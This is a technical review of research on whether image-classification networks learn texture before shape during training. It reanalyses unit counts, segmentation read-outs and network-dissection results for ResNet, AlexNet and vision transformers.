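Islam and colleagues plotted the counts but gave no table of them. Their formula for the counts still limits how much the counts can have changed during training. (The calculations with the formula here and below are this report's own.) A layer that responds only to texture gets a shape share of 12.5%, which is 257 of the 2,048 units in stage 5. The finished networks have 349 shape units in that stage after training on ImageNet and 536 after training on Stylized ImageNet, and according to Islam and colleagues the networks trained from scratch differ only slightly from these. The shape count can therefore have risen by at most about 90 units on ImageNet and about 280 on Stylized ImageNet. In stage 4, which has 1,024 units, the minimum is 128 and the finished ImageNet network has about 157, so the count can have risen by at most about 30.

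The finished stylised network may have started from ImageNet weights. Even if it did, its high shape count at stage 5 does not depend on having seen photographs first, because a network trained from scratch without photographs reaches nearly the same count.

The start of the curves is harder to interpret. The 18 checkpoints are five epochs apart, and the paper's text doesn't settle whether they run from epoch 0 to 85 or from 5 to 90. If the first checkpoint is the untrained network, the network did not learn its texture units. They can appear because random filters, averaged over all positions, give values that depend on an image's overall colour, contrast and graininess, which repainting changes. If the first checkpoint is epoch 5, the network has already had about 25,000 updates, and the curve misses any earlier changes. Either way, a high texture count at the first checkpoint is poor evidence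 that networks learn texture before shape.

### Why stylised images should speed up the change

Take one unit just before the final layer, with value $z$, and the weight $w_c$ that connects it to class $c$. At the start of training, the network gives each of the 1,000 classes roughly the same probability. If the classes are equally common, the average gradient of the loss $L$ for that weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} \approx \frac{1}{1000}\left(\bar z - \bar z_c\right),$$

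where $\bar z$ is the unit's mean over all training images and $\bar z_c$ its mean over images of class $c$. Suppose the unit responds to fur. In photographs its mean is higher for tabby cats than for images in general, so the gradient is negative and training raises the weight. In Stylized ImageNet, each image has the surface of a randomly chosen painting. A unit that responds only to brushwork has about the same mean for every class, the difference is close to zero, and the weight has no reason to grow. A unit that responds to pointed ears still separates cats from buses.

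On stylised images, a brushwork unit that acquires some weight also adds random variation to the class scores, which raises the loss. Training then shrinks either the weight or the unit's response to brushwork. So the texture count should fall faster on stylised images than on natural ones, and the shape count should rise faster.

On photographs, shape and texture cues both lower the loss, which fits the slower change. It is less obvious why the texture count falls at all. It may fall because the texture pairs share the colour and contrast of a whole surface, while a classifier does better by ignoring some of the differences in colour and lighting between photographs of the same class. Nobody seems to have tested this.

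A recent experiment supports the general mechanism. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) blended an artificial texture into each image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each texture belonged to one class, and they varied how often it matched the object's class. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 from scratch under each condition, then tested them on images whose texture and object belonged to different classes.

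| Texture matched the object's class in training | Answers following the object | Answers following the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time (chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The chance condition resembles Stylized ImageNet, except that the photograph's textures remain under the overlay. Park and colleagues also found the effect of a predictive texture in a small vision transformer trained on synthetic shapes, which classified by texture in 93.7% of cases when shape and texture conflicted. These experiments measured the networks' outputs, so they support the explanation for the curves but do not reproduce the curves.

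### How the shape count can rise when no shape is learned

A weaker response to texture raises the shape count, so the rise on ImageNet may not mean that the classifier encodes shape more strongly. For example, if the texture score fell from 0.80 to 0.60, the shape count could rise even if the corrected shape score, the mean correlation over shape pairs after removing the effect of texture, stayed at 0.10 throughout training.

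| | Corrected shape score | Texture score | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.10 | 0.80 | 317 | 779 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.10 | 0.60 | 355 | 680 |

The shape count rises by 38 units although the network has learned nothing about shape. About three fifths of the rise occurs because the softmax divides a fixed total, and the rest because a weaker response to texture lowers the shape score less. The count would still rise, from 330 to 355, if the network lost some of its shape signal and the corrected score fell from 0.15 to 0.10 over the same period.

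The later row is close to the finished ImageNet network, which has 349 shape units and 692 texture units. The whole ImageNet curve could therefore have come about this way. If the curve started at the floor of 257, about three quarters of its rise would be due to the falling texture score and about a quarter to any growth in shape.

The ImageNet results do support a weaker claim, that texture became less dominant relative to the content of the photograph during training. The ratio of the two counts doesn't involve the residual, and its logarithm, which equals the corrected shape score minus 1.25 times the texture score, rose during training. It is unclear whether the response to content itself grew. The plotted curves could help answer this, since both scores can be calculated from the two counts at a checkpoint.

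The evidence is stronger for the stylised network, which almost certainly gained shape signal during training. If its corrected shape score had stayed at 0.10 and its response to texture had vanished, its count would be only 469. A count of 536 requires a corrected shape score of at least 0.28, whatever the texture score, and the finished network's is about 0.40. An untrained network could hardly start that high. If its corrected score were above about 0.21, its count would exceed the ImageNet network's final 349, and the ImageNet count would have had to fall during training.

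It is less certain when the stylised network gained its shape encoding. A shape score of 0.10 is compatible with any count up to 469, so some of the network's early lead may come from a faster loss of texture.

### "The first few epochs"

According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, networks learn most of their shape information in "the first few epochs", which Islam and colleagues shortened on their conference slides to "Shape is learned early during training". This seems to conflict with the growing shape count because the claim rests mainly on a different measurement at the ImageNet checkpoints. Read-outs could recover object outlines after 10 epochs almost as well as at the end of training.

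Both findings can be true. A read-out needs only a few units that carry the outline, so the share of the layer that depends on the photograph can keep changing after the outline is fully recoverable. The count also averages each unit over all positions before comparing images, so it discards the object's location, which is most of what a read-out needs to draw an outline. On ImageNet, as the calculation above shows, the later growth in the count may reflect a loss of texture.

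The claim that shape is learned early is therefore about when shape can be recovered from the network's representations. The unit counts do not independently support this claim, although Islam and colleagues describe the recovery and unit-count results as similar.

### One architecture and one way of repainting

The time course comes from ResNet-50 alone, and Islam and colleagues report no repeated runs from different random starting weights. Repeated runs would matter most for the ImageNet curve, because its rise of at most 90 units is small enough that it could be variation between runs.

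The difference between the finished networks is better supported. Islam and colleagues also counted units in AlexNet and VGG-16, and their 2022 follow-up adds ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. The results are very similar when converted to corrected shape scores.

| Network | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| VGG-16 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
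| ResNet-34 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

All ten scores share a weakness, because Islam and colleagues made their test images with AdaIN, the same program that produced Stylized ImageNet. The stylised networks had therefore trained on the program's output, while the ImageNet networks had never seen it. The training styles came from paintings and the test styles from photographed surfaces, but the program's distortions were the same in both. The cue-conflict test of Geirhos and colleagues does not have this overlap.

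An ordinary ResNet-50 performs poorly on stylised images of any kind, which may explain part of its low shape score. It may respond to shape more consistently in photographs. This caveat also applies to every checkpoint on the ImageNet curve.

### Training a network to raise its own shape count

If a larger shape count made a network rely more on shape, then training for the count should change the network's answers. Islam and colleagues provided something close to a test of this in *Maximizing Mutual Shape Information*. They repainted each training image in the styles of two different paintings, and the network processed the original and both repainted versions. The full loss is

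$$L = l_{\text{photo}} + 0.8\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2) + 0.1\,(l_a + l_b).$$

The terms $l_{\text{photo}}$, $l_a$ and $l_b$ are ordinary classification losses for the three images, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the representations of the two repainted versions. The middle term is the negative of the bound on mutual information, so lowering the loss raises the bound. It is 0 when $\rho$ is 0, −0.14 when $\rho$ is 0.5 and −0.83 when $\rho$ is 0.9. It gets steeper as $\rho$ grows, so it mostly strengthens agreement that already exists.

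There is a wrinkle in the notation. In the unit count, each correlation belongs to one unit and runs over many image pairs. In the 2022 paper the index on $\rho$ refers to a sample, which suggests that the loss compares the 2,048 values for one image with the 2,048 values for its partner. The two are related but not identical. The extra term still raised the shape count in every network that they trained on stylised images, alone or mixed with photographs:

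| Network | Training images | Shape units, without → with the term | Shape bias, without → with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | stylised | 26.2% → 36.0% | 79.8% → 83.1% |
| ResNet-34 | stylised | 28.1% → 34.2% | 86.6% → 87.5% |
| ResNet-18 | stylised | 26.4% → 35.9% | 82.1% → 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | stylised and natural | 23.7% → 32.7% | 39.3% → 51.9% |
| ResNet-34 | stylised and natural | 23.4% → 30.3% | 43.8% → 46.6% |
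| ResNet-18 | stylised and natural | 23.4% → 31.4% | 39.2% → 56.3% |

With stylised images alone, shape bias rose by at most 4.3 percentage points in any of the three networks, but the term raised ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on Stylized ImageNet from 50.6% to 54.2%. With mixed training images, the effect on shape bias ranged from 2.8 to 17.1 points, and larger changes in the unit count did not consistently come with larger effects.

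The ResNet-50 trained on mixed images with the extra term has a larger share of shape units than the one trained on stylised images without it (32.7% against 26.2%), but a far lower shape bias (51.9% against 79.8%). The choice of training images affected the models' answers more than the share of shape units did.

These networks were fully trained, but the result suggests that during training, too, the share of units that encode shape can rise by a few percentage points between checkpoints without changing the network's classifications. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), a ResNet-50 with ordinary training remained texture-biased throughout, with an average shape bias of about 0.43.

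### Has anyone repeated the time course?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet curves, or an equivalent for vision transformers. Oliveira and colleagues counted units in transformers, but only after training.

The closest evidence on shape and texture comes from the 2025 paper on double descent. It tracked the balance between the two over training in convolutional networks, under conditions where the test error falls, rises and then falls again, and found that the balance can reverse direction when the error does. The steady shift from texture to shape in the 2021 curves may therefore depend on how the network is trained.

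The closest comparable work applies the same counting method to video networks during training. In *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) tracked how many units encode information visible in a single frame and how many encode information that needs several frames. Nearly all their networks reached their final balance within the first half of training. The exception was a network for separating moving objects from the background, when trained on two datasets together. In a transformer that outlines objects in video, the multi-frame share rose throughout training in the last layer of the encoder, which processes the frames, while the single-frame share fell. In the last layer of the decoder, which produces the outlines, the multi-frame share jumped by more than four percentage points in the first epoch and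 then declined. The share can therefore change in opposite directions in two layers of one network, which is a reason not to generalise from stage 5 of a ResNet-50.

Two other transformer studies find a move towards shape using different measures. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignement*, tested checkpoints of a transformer that learns to match images with captions. Its answers on cue-conflict images leaned strongly towards texture at first and less strongly later. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) trained transformers on simulated retinal waves, the patterns of activity that sweep across the eye before birth. Untrained transformers grouped objects by colour. After training, their later layers grouped objects by shape, and this grouping was more robust in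 models trained on more images, from 10,000 up to 160,000. However, that experiment tests shape against colour rather than texture, and compares separately trained models rather than checkpoints from one run.

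## Recovering object outlines from frozen checkpoints

The unit count discards an object's position, so it can't show whether a representation contains the object's outline. Islam and colleagues tested for the outline separately, using read-outs that predict which pixels belong to an object from a frozen network's representation. Their claim that networks learn shape early is based mainly on these results.

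### How the read-outs work

The read-out passes the grid of units at the end of a stage through either one or three convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters. Only these layers are trained. A single layer combines each grid position with its eight neighbours. Three layers combine a 7 × 7 block of positions, which for a 224-pixel image is the whole stage 5 grid of a ResNet-50.

Islam and colleagues set two tasks, using the photographs and pixel annotations of PASCAL VOC. In binary segmentation, the read-out labels each pixel as object or background. In semantic segmentation, it also has to name the object's class, choosing among 20 classes and background. They trained a separate read-out for each task. Both scores are mIoU. If $P_c$ is the set of pixels that the read-out assigns to class $c$ and $T_c$ the set that the annotators assigned to it, then

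$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{|P_c \cap T_c|}{|P_c \cup T_c|},$$

and mIoU is the average over classes, times 100. Below, the outline score is the mIoU for binary segmentation, and the class-mask score is the mIoU for semantic segmentation.

The two scores have very different baselines. If objects cover a quarter of all pixels and a read-out labels every pixel background, its IoU is 75 for background and 0 for every other class. Averaging over two classes gives an outline score of 37.5, while averaging over 21 classes gives a class-mask score of 3.6.

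A good outline score also doesn't require an accurate outline. If an object measures 100 by 100 pixels in a 200 by 200 image, and the predicted mask is 8 pixels too big on every side, the IoU is 74 for the object and 88 for the background. The outline score is then about 81, as high as any frozen network in these experiments reaches. A blob that covers a dog but blurs its ears and legs could score in this range.

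### An untrained network and one trained for the task

Islam and colleagues ran the same read-outs on a network with random weights and on one that they trained end to end, meaning that its own weights changed along with the read-out's. They treat these as the lower and upper bounds. The end-to-end network very probably started from ImageNet weights, because PASCAL VOC alone is too small to train a ResNet this well. These are the scores for ResNet-50:

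| Network | One layer: outline | One layer: class mask | Three layers: outline | Three layers: class mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, frozen | 48.0 | 6.1 | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 70.6 | 50.9 | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained end to end | 80.2 | 62.7 | 82.2 | 68.1 |

An untrained network reaches 58.0 because random filters respond differently to a dark dog and to pale sand, and those responses keep their positions on the grid. The read-out can learn which differences usually separate an object from its surroundings. It can't learn much about class this way, so the class-mask score stays near the bottom.

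The table also shows that two extra read-out layers raise the outline score by 10.0 points on the untrained network and by 9.2 on the ImageNet-trained one. The benefit of ImageNet training is therefore about the same with either read-out, 22.6 points with one layer and 21.8 with three. It also hardly depends on the read-out for ResNet-34 (about 20 points) and ResNet-101 (about 26). Most of the outline score gained with the stronger read-out seems to come from the read-out itself. For class masks, the extra layers add nothing on the untrained network but 10.7 points on the trained one, so there they do extract information learned in training.

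### The first ten epochs

Islam and colleagues trained new read-outs on checkpoints from every fifth epoch of their ImageNet run. After 10 epochs, the outline score was 77.1, or 97.1% of its final 79.4, and the class-mask score was 52.9, or 88.2% of its final 60.0. They concluded that the network learns most of both kinds of information within 10 epochs, and that a small but significant part of the class information comes later.

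Taken at face value, these percentages suggest that outlines are ahead of classes. But they give training credit for the outlines that a read-out can draw from random weights. The final scores are close to those of the three-layer read-out in the table above and far from those of the one-layer read-out, so the curve almost certainly used three layers, and the baselines to subtract are 58.0 and 6.0. The subtraction is this report's own calculation:

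$$\frac{77.1-58.0}{79.4-58.0} = \frac{19.1}{21.4} \approx 89\%, \qquad \frac{52.9-6.0}{60.0-6.0} = \frac{46.9}{54.0} \approx 87\%.$$

| | Outline | Class mask |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Epoch 10 | 77.1 | 52.9 |
| End of training | 79.4 | 60.0 |
| Epoch 10 as a share of the final score | 97.1% | 88.2% |
| The same share above the untrained network | 89% | 87% |

After the correction, most of the outline score's lead disappears. The remaining lead is too small to interpret, because the curve comes from one training run and an outline score half a point lower at epoch 10 would remove it. Both scores still rise early, with nearly nine tenths of their eventual gain reached after a ninth of the training.

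The later gains look larger, though, when measured against the room left for improvement, and scores get harder to raise as they approach a ceiling. If the ceilings are the end-to-end network's scores of 82.2 for outlines and 68.1 for class masks, then between epoch 10 and the end of training the outline score closed 45% of the remaining gap and the class-mask score 47%. On this scale, late training still improved both substantially, and again by about the same proportion. Islam and colleagues point out that the later gain in class information coincides with the drops in the learning rate, but such drops raise most training curves.

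By epoch 10 the network has had about 50,000 updates, so it may have come to encode classes well after outlines within that period. Islam and colleagues report the curve only for ImageNet, since their read-outs for Stylized ImageNet come from the fully trained network alone.

### Outline and class at different stages

Depth separates outline from class better than time does. With the one-layer read-out, Islam and colleagues got these scores from the finished ImageNet networks:

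| Stage | ResNet-50: outline | ResNet-50: class mask | ResNet-101: outline | ResNet-101: class mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7 | 4.6 | 42.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 6.4 | 53.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 59.6 | 10.9 | 57.7 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 33.9 | 73.2 | 43.6 |
| 5 | 70.6 | 50.9 | 72.1 | 51.9 |

Between stages 4 and 5 of ResNet-50, the outline score doesn't change while the class-mask score rises by 17 points. In ResNet-101, the outline score falls slightly. Read-out accuracy therefore reaches its maximum one stage earlier for an object's location than for its class. Nobody has run these stage-by-stage read-outs on checkpoints, which would show whether outlines also become recoverable from stage 4 earlier in training.

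Islam and colleagues describe the amount of shape information in stages 1 to 3 as surprising. Some of it is probably there without any training. With the same read-out, the untrained network scores 48.0 at its last stage, more than the trained network scores at stage 1. Islam and colleagues give no scores for the untrained network's early stages.

A one-layer read-out does better when it combines stages. It scores 66.0 for outlines with stages 2 and 3, and 77.3 with stages 2 to 5, nearly 7 points more than with stage 5 alone. The class-mask score rises from 50.9 to 53.7. Adding stage 1 makes no difference to the outlines. Islam and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the early stages hold shape information that the late ones don't capture. But a three-layer read-out scores 79.8 from stage 5 alone, more than the one-layer read-out scores with every stage. Much of the missing information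 must therefore have been in stage 5, in a form that a single layer could not use. The early stages have finer grids, so they may just make edges easier to place.

### Drawing an outline from texture

Recovering an outline from a network does not prove that the network represents shape independently of texture. For example, suppose an image shows a cat on a lawn and a unit responds only to fur. Before the final averaging, the unit's values are high at every position on the cat and low on the grass, so a read-out that copies this map produces the cat's silhouette.

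Repainting makes this harder, because AdaIN covers the cat and the lawn in the same texture. Islam and colleagues tested the read-outs of three finished networks on stylised versions of the validation photographs:

| ResNet-50 trained on | Photographs: outline | Photographs: class mask | Stylised: outline | Stylised: class mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
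| both, then ImageNet alone | 77.8 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 9.0 |

On photographs, the ImageNet network gives the best outlines, even though it has the fewest shape units of the three networks in the unit count. On stylised images, its outline score is not far above 37.5, the score a read-out would get by labelling everything background. One would expect this if the read-out had been finding objects partly by their surfaces.

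Another possible explanation is how the read-outs were trained. The paper describes the stylised pictures only as validation images, so the read-outs had apparently trained on ordinary photographs. Repainting could then make a read-out fail by shifting the values it relies on, even if the outline is still in the representation and a newly trained read-out could find it. An untrained network tested on the same stylised images would help check this, but the comparison doesn't include one. The Stylized ImageNet network also had an advantage because it had trained on images from the same repainting program.

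Islam and colleagues use the test mainly to separate encoding where an object is from encoding what it is. They treat the difference between the outline and class-mask scores as an approximate measure of shape information that has no class attached. The difference is 37.2 for the ImageNet network and 33.9 for the Stylized ImageNet one. The size of the difference is weak evidence of such information, though, because it would also be about 34 for the read-out that labels everything background. This happens because the outline score averages over 2 classes and the class-mask score over 21.

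The separate scores are more informative. The Stylized ImageNet network finds roughly where the objects are in repainted images, since 60.3 is far above 37.5, but its class-mask score is half its score on photographs. In the paper's example images, its masks for a single object contain patches of several classes. The network can still classify the whole image correctly by shape, so correct classification does not require the right label at every position.

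### Keeping and removing shape and texture units

The fur example is also relevant to two experiments in which Islam and colleagues tried to link the read-outs to the unit count. They ranked the units of stage 5 by how consistently each responds to the same shape or to the same texture. In the first experiment, they set all but the top few per cent of units in one ranking to zero and trained new read-outs on the remaining units. In the ImageNet network, read-outs trained on texture units produced better outlines and class masks than those trained on shape units, but in the Stylized ImageNet network, shape units gave better results.

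They interpret this as a difference in what the networks rely on. The ImageNet result also shows that the most texture-specific units can be the better source of outlines, at least in photographs. So when the outline score rises early in ImageNet training, the rise may well come from units that were counted as texture units.

In the second experiment, they removed up to 300 top-ranked shape, texture or residual units and ran the existing read-outs without retraining them.

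| Units removed | ImageNet: outline | ImageNet: class mask | Stylized: outline | Stylized: class mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.6 | 50.9 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| 300 shape units | 61.6 | 38.0 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| 300 texture units | 66.3 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
| 300 residual units | 62.9 | 40.0 | 62.3 | 30.1 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that the Stylized ImageNet network relies more on its shape units. They note that its class-mask score falls by 11.3 points when the number of removed shape units rises from 100 to 300, compared with 8.4 points for the ImageNet network. But the Stylized ImageNet network's score also falls by 11.3 points, from 39.2 to 27.9, when the number of removed texture units rises from 100 to 300.

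The two networks aren't comparable here because the ImageNet network's starting scores come from the one-layer read-out and the Stylized ImageNet network's come from the three-layer read-out. The Stylized ImageNet scores fall further whichever 300 units are set to zero, including residual units. This may only be because a deeper read-out is more sensitive to zeroed units.

Comparisons within one network avoid this problem but give little support to the conclusion. In the Stylized ImageNet network, removing 300 shape units hurts class masks slightly more than removing 300 texture units, but hurts outlines less. In the ImageNet network, removing shape units hurts outlines more. The scores are also noisy. The outline score of the Stylized ImageNet network rises from 57.3 with 200 shape units removed to 58.6 with 300 removed.

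The experiment in which Islam and colleagues kept units and retrained the read-outs is better evidence, because each read-out could adapt to the units it had. Both experiments measure damage to a read-out, and neither shows what the classifier itself uses. Islam and colleagues did not check how its ImageNet predictions changed.

### Reading out the name of the shape

Hermann and colleagues used linear read-outs to classify the shape or texture of cue-conflict images, which is easier than drawing an object's outline. The read-outs were more accurate on shape than on texture in AlexNet's convolutional layers, but more accurate on texture in ResNet-50.

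In AlexNet, shape accuracy was high throughout the convolutional layers, while texture accuracy rose towards it. In the fully connected layers, shape accuracy fell and texture accuracy kept rising. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information. In ResNet-50, however, shape information is lost at the final averaging step, which has no trainable weights and would discard the arrangement of an object's parts in any network.

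The ResNet-50 in this experiment classified only 15.7% of cue-conflict images by shape, although a linear read-out could identify the shape in 66.2%. Hermann and colleagues also compared images without a trained read-out. For each cue-conflict image, they found the most similar other images in a ResNet-50's representation, excluding any made from the same source pictures. The match shared only the texture in 60.5% of cases and only the shape in 4.3%. The representation contains shape information, but shape contributes so little to the overall similarity between images that a trained read-out is needed to extract it.

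The shape accuracies are probably somewhat inflated. For each test, Hermann and colleagues held out about one in ten of the shape pictures and one in three of the texture pictures. The test set contained 40% of the images, which is what it would contain if it included every image with either a held-out shape or a held-out texture. If it was built that way, only about a quarter of the test images had an unfamiliar shape picture, and the rest reused one from the read-out's training images with a different texture. About five sixths had an unfamiliar texture picture, so the texture task was harder in this respect, which may partly explain AlexNet's higher accuracy for shape. This doesn't affect the decline across AlexNet's last layers, because the test was the same for every layer.

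The texture figures have a different problem. The style-transfer program that made the images uses the features of an ImageNet network, so the textures consist of exactly the statistics that such networks compute. People told to classify the images by texture were correct only 14.2% of the time.

### Read-outs for whole objects in transformers

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained read-outs on frozen vision transformers to decide whether two patches of an image belong to the same object. This task requires more than naming an object but less than tracing its outline. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The best layer of a large transformer trained to classify ImageNet reached 84.2%. DINOv2-Large, which learned from images without labels, reached 90.2%, and MAE, which learned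 by filling in hidden parts of images, reached 76.3%. Because the architectures are similar, Li and colleagues infer that the ability comes from the training objective.

The linear read-outs of Li and colleagues did much worse than the ones that multiply patch values. Suppose a unit has the value +1 on every patch of one dog and −1 on every patch of another. A linear read-out adds the values of two patches, which gives +2 or −2 for the same dog and 0 for different dogs, so no single threshold separates the two cases. Multiplying the values gives +1 for the same dog and −1 for different dogs. A poor score can therefore mean that the read-out was unable to express the answer, and a good score can mean that the read-out computed the answer itself.

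The best layer for recovering outlines was about two fifths of the way up in the ImageNet classifier and nearly four fifths of the way up in DINOv2-Large. Later layers of DINOv2-Large increasingly grouped patches by class. In a picture of two identical red cars and a third of another make, its middle layers separated the cars and its upper layers grouped them together. Similarly, in the ResNets, class information keeps increasing after the outline has stopped improving.

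Li and colleagues also altered the part of DINOv2-Large's representation that the read-out uses. When they shuffled it among the patches of an image, the class-mask score of a retrained segmentation layer fell from 44.1 to 39.2, and the model did worse on its own training objective. Shuffling any sizeable part of a representation would probably do some harm. But when they instead gave every patch the average signal for its object, the score for masks of individual objects rose from 35.1 to 37.0, which suggests that this part carries information about objects. They tested only finished models and make no causal claim about performance on other tasks.

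A good score on patch pairs still doesn't mean that the network holds an object together as a whole. Two random patches of one object are usually close to each other, so a read-out can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the same-object signal depends on distance. In DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, the read-out gave neighbouring patches of one object a 0.69 probability of belonging together, and patches more than 15 steps apart only 0.44. The fall followed

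$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c,$$

where $d$ is the distance in patches, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 and the floor $c$ about 0.43. The floor seems to reflect class, because the read-outs were also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes.

Singal repeated the measurement with three read-outs of different strength. The signal declined with distance with all three, but on one set of images the size of the decline ranged from 0.19 to 0.44. It would be sensible to test the outline curves the same way, since a finding that a score rises, and roughly when, is more trustworthy if it holds for several read-outs. The published percentages for epoch 10 come from only one.

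### Outlines can also become harder to recover

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the ImageNet outline curve for a supervised classifier or published one for Stylized ImageNet. The closest newer work studies networks trained without labels and found that outlines can become easier to recover during training, then harder.

In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 16 self-supervised methods, most of them for 800 epochs, and fitted linear read-outs to predict class masks from a checkpoint every 10 epochs. In all 16, some earlier checkpoint gave better masks than the last one, even though image classification generally kept improving. To choose a good checkpoint without annotations, they estimated how well each representation separates groups of patches and how many dimensions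 it uses. On PASCAL VOC, the chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 0.7 points or less for eight of the nine methods that used a ResNet-50, and by 5.7 points for the ninth. The gains varied more among transformers. Using the chosen checkpoint instead of the final one raised the score from 45.8 to 56.3 for DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2, and from 5.9 to 42.0 for MoCo v3.

When Dai and colleagues trained and tested DINO on the same collection of photographs, the score still fell by 4.0 points from its best checkpoint to its last, so overfitting to the training pictures doesn't explain the decline. They attribute the losses in MoCo v3 to the patch representations collapsing into fewer dimensions, and those in DINO to the groups becoming harder to tell apart.

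*DINOv3* (2025) reports the same pattern in much larger transformers. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout training, but the class-mask score of a linear read-out began to fall after about 200,000 updates and, in the largest model, dropped below its early level. At 200,000 updates, the patches most similar to a given patch were close to it. By 600,000, many unrelated patches elsewhere in the image resembled it too. Training the model to reproduce the patch similarities of one of its own early checkpoints improved the masks within 10,000 updates. A checkpoint from 100,000 updates worked about as well as one from 200,000, but one from a million made the masks worse.

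Neither study included a supervised classifier, and Islam and colleagues' ResNet-50 showed no such decline between epoch 10 and the end of training at epoch 90. Most of the runs that Dai and colleagues followed were about nine times as long.

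## Labelling single units as training proceeds

Read-outs combine many units, so they can recover an object's outline even if no single unit responds to the object. Network dissection labels each unit individually with the visual concept it matches best. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in *Network Dissection* (2017), and the same group then used it to follow a network through training.

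### How network dissection names a unit

The method needs pictures in which people have marked the concepts. Bau and colleagues merged five annotated collections into one, called Broden. Its 1,197 concepts are colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's value at each position of its grid.
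2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the annotations by interpolation, and mark the area above the threshold. This area is the unit's mask.
4. Measure how well the masks overlap with the annotated regions of each concept.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the largest overlap, if that overlap is above 0.04.

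The overlap is again the intersection over union, here between a unit's masks and a concept's annotated regions. Bau and colleagues sum the intersections and the unions separately over all pictures with labels of the concept's category, then divide the first total by the second. A unit whose overlap passes the cut-off is a detector. To summarise a layer, they count its unique detectors, so three units that detect dogs count once.

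A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks, because a mask this small can cover only a small part of a large region. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels in the relevant pictures, the cut-off implies the following requirements.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Share of the mask that must fall on it |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 10% | 81% |
| more than 12.5% | impossible |

A unit therefore needs much more of its mask on a concept to be labelled with it when the concept is common. Every pixel in Broden has one of 11 colour names, so the average colour covers 9% of the pixels, and a unit needs about three quarters of its mask on that colour to be labelled with it. A unit can be labelled a detector for a rare object even when nine tenths of its mask lies outside that object.

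### AlexNet learning to recognise scenes

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) examined the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet at successive points in its training. The network was trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts.

Object and part detectors began to appear at about 10,000 updates, about 3% of the network's standard run of 300,000. With batches of 256 images, that is 2.56 million images, or slightly more than one pass through the data. On ImageNet, 10,000 updates would take two epochs, less than the gap between Islam and colleagues' checkpoints.

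Some labels appeared even sooner. One unit detected snowy mountains by update 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the training data. Snowy mountains are a scene class in Places, so this unit had probably learned to detect one of the classes the network was trained to predict. Two other units first detected roads, and later one detected cars and the other airplanes.

Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that units move from one category of concept to another. Units in this layer did not become texture or material detectors before becoming object or part detectors. The evidence is fairly limited, since the published histories cover six units from one run. Three more runs from different starting weights ended with similar numbers of detectors, but the paper gives no training curves for them.

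### A layer can shift although no unit converts

This can be true even though the unit counts move from texture towards shape during training, because a layer's balance can change without any texture detector changing type. Suppose that, of ten units, two start out as texture detectors and eight match nothing. If six of the eight later become object detectors, texture's share of the named units falls from 100% to 25%, but both texture detectors remain.

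The shape count uses repainted photographs, whereas dissection uses ordinary ones, so dissection can label a unit a cat detector even if it responds only to fur.

Broden's categories make this problem worse. Its 47 texture labels, such as "striped" and "polka-dotted", come from a separate set of texture photographs, while a road in a street scene counts as an object. A unit that responded only to the grey grain of asphalt could therefore get the label "road" and count as an object detector. The two units whose labels changed from road to car and from road to airplane may have switched from texture to shape, as the texture-to-shape account predicts, with both labels recorded as objects. Or they may have responded to the road's flat layout from the start. Dissecting the same checkpoints with repainted photographs would help distinguish these possibilities.

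### Units that do change type

Zhou and colleagues' own fine-tuning experiments contain a counterexample. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places365, a related scene collection. One unit that had detected white dogs passed through "white" and "crystalline" before it settled on "waterfall". White is a colour and crystalline is one of Broden's textures, so this unit did match a texture before a thing. In the same network, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 that changed by what the old and new concepts had in common:

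- similar shape: 47 units
- similar texture: 31
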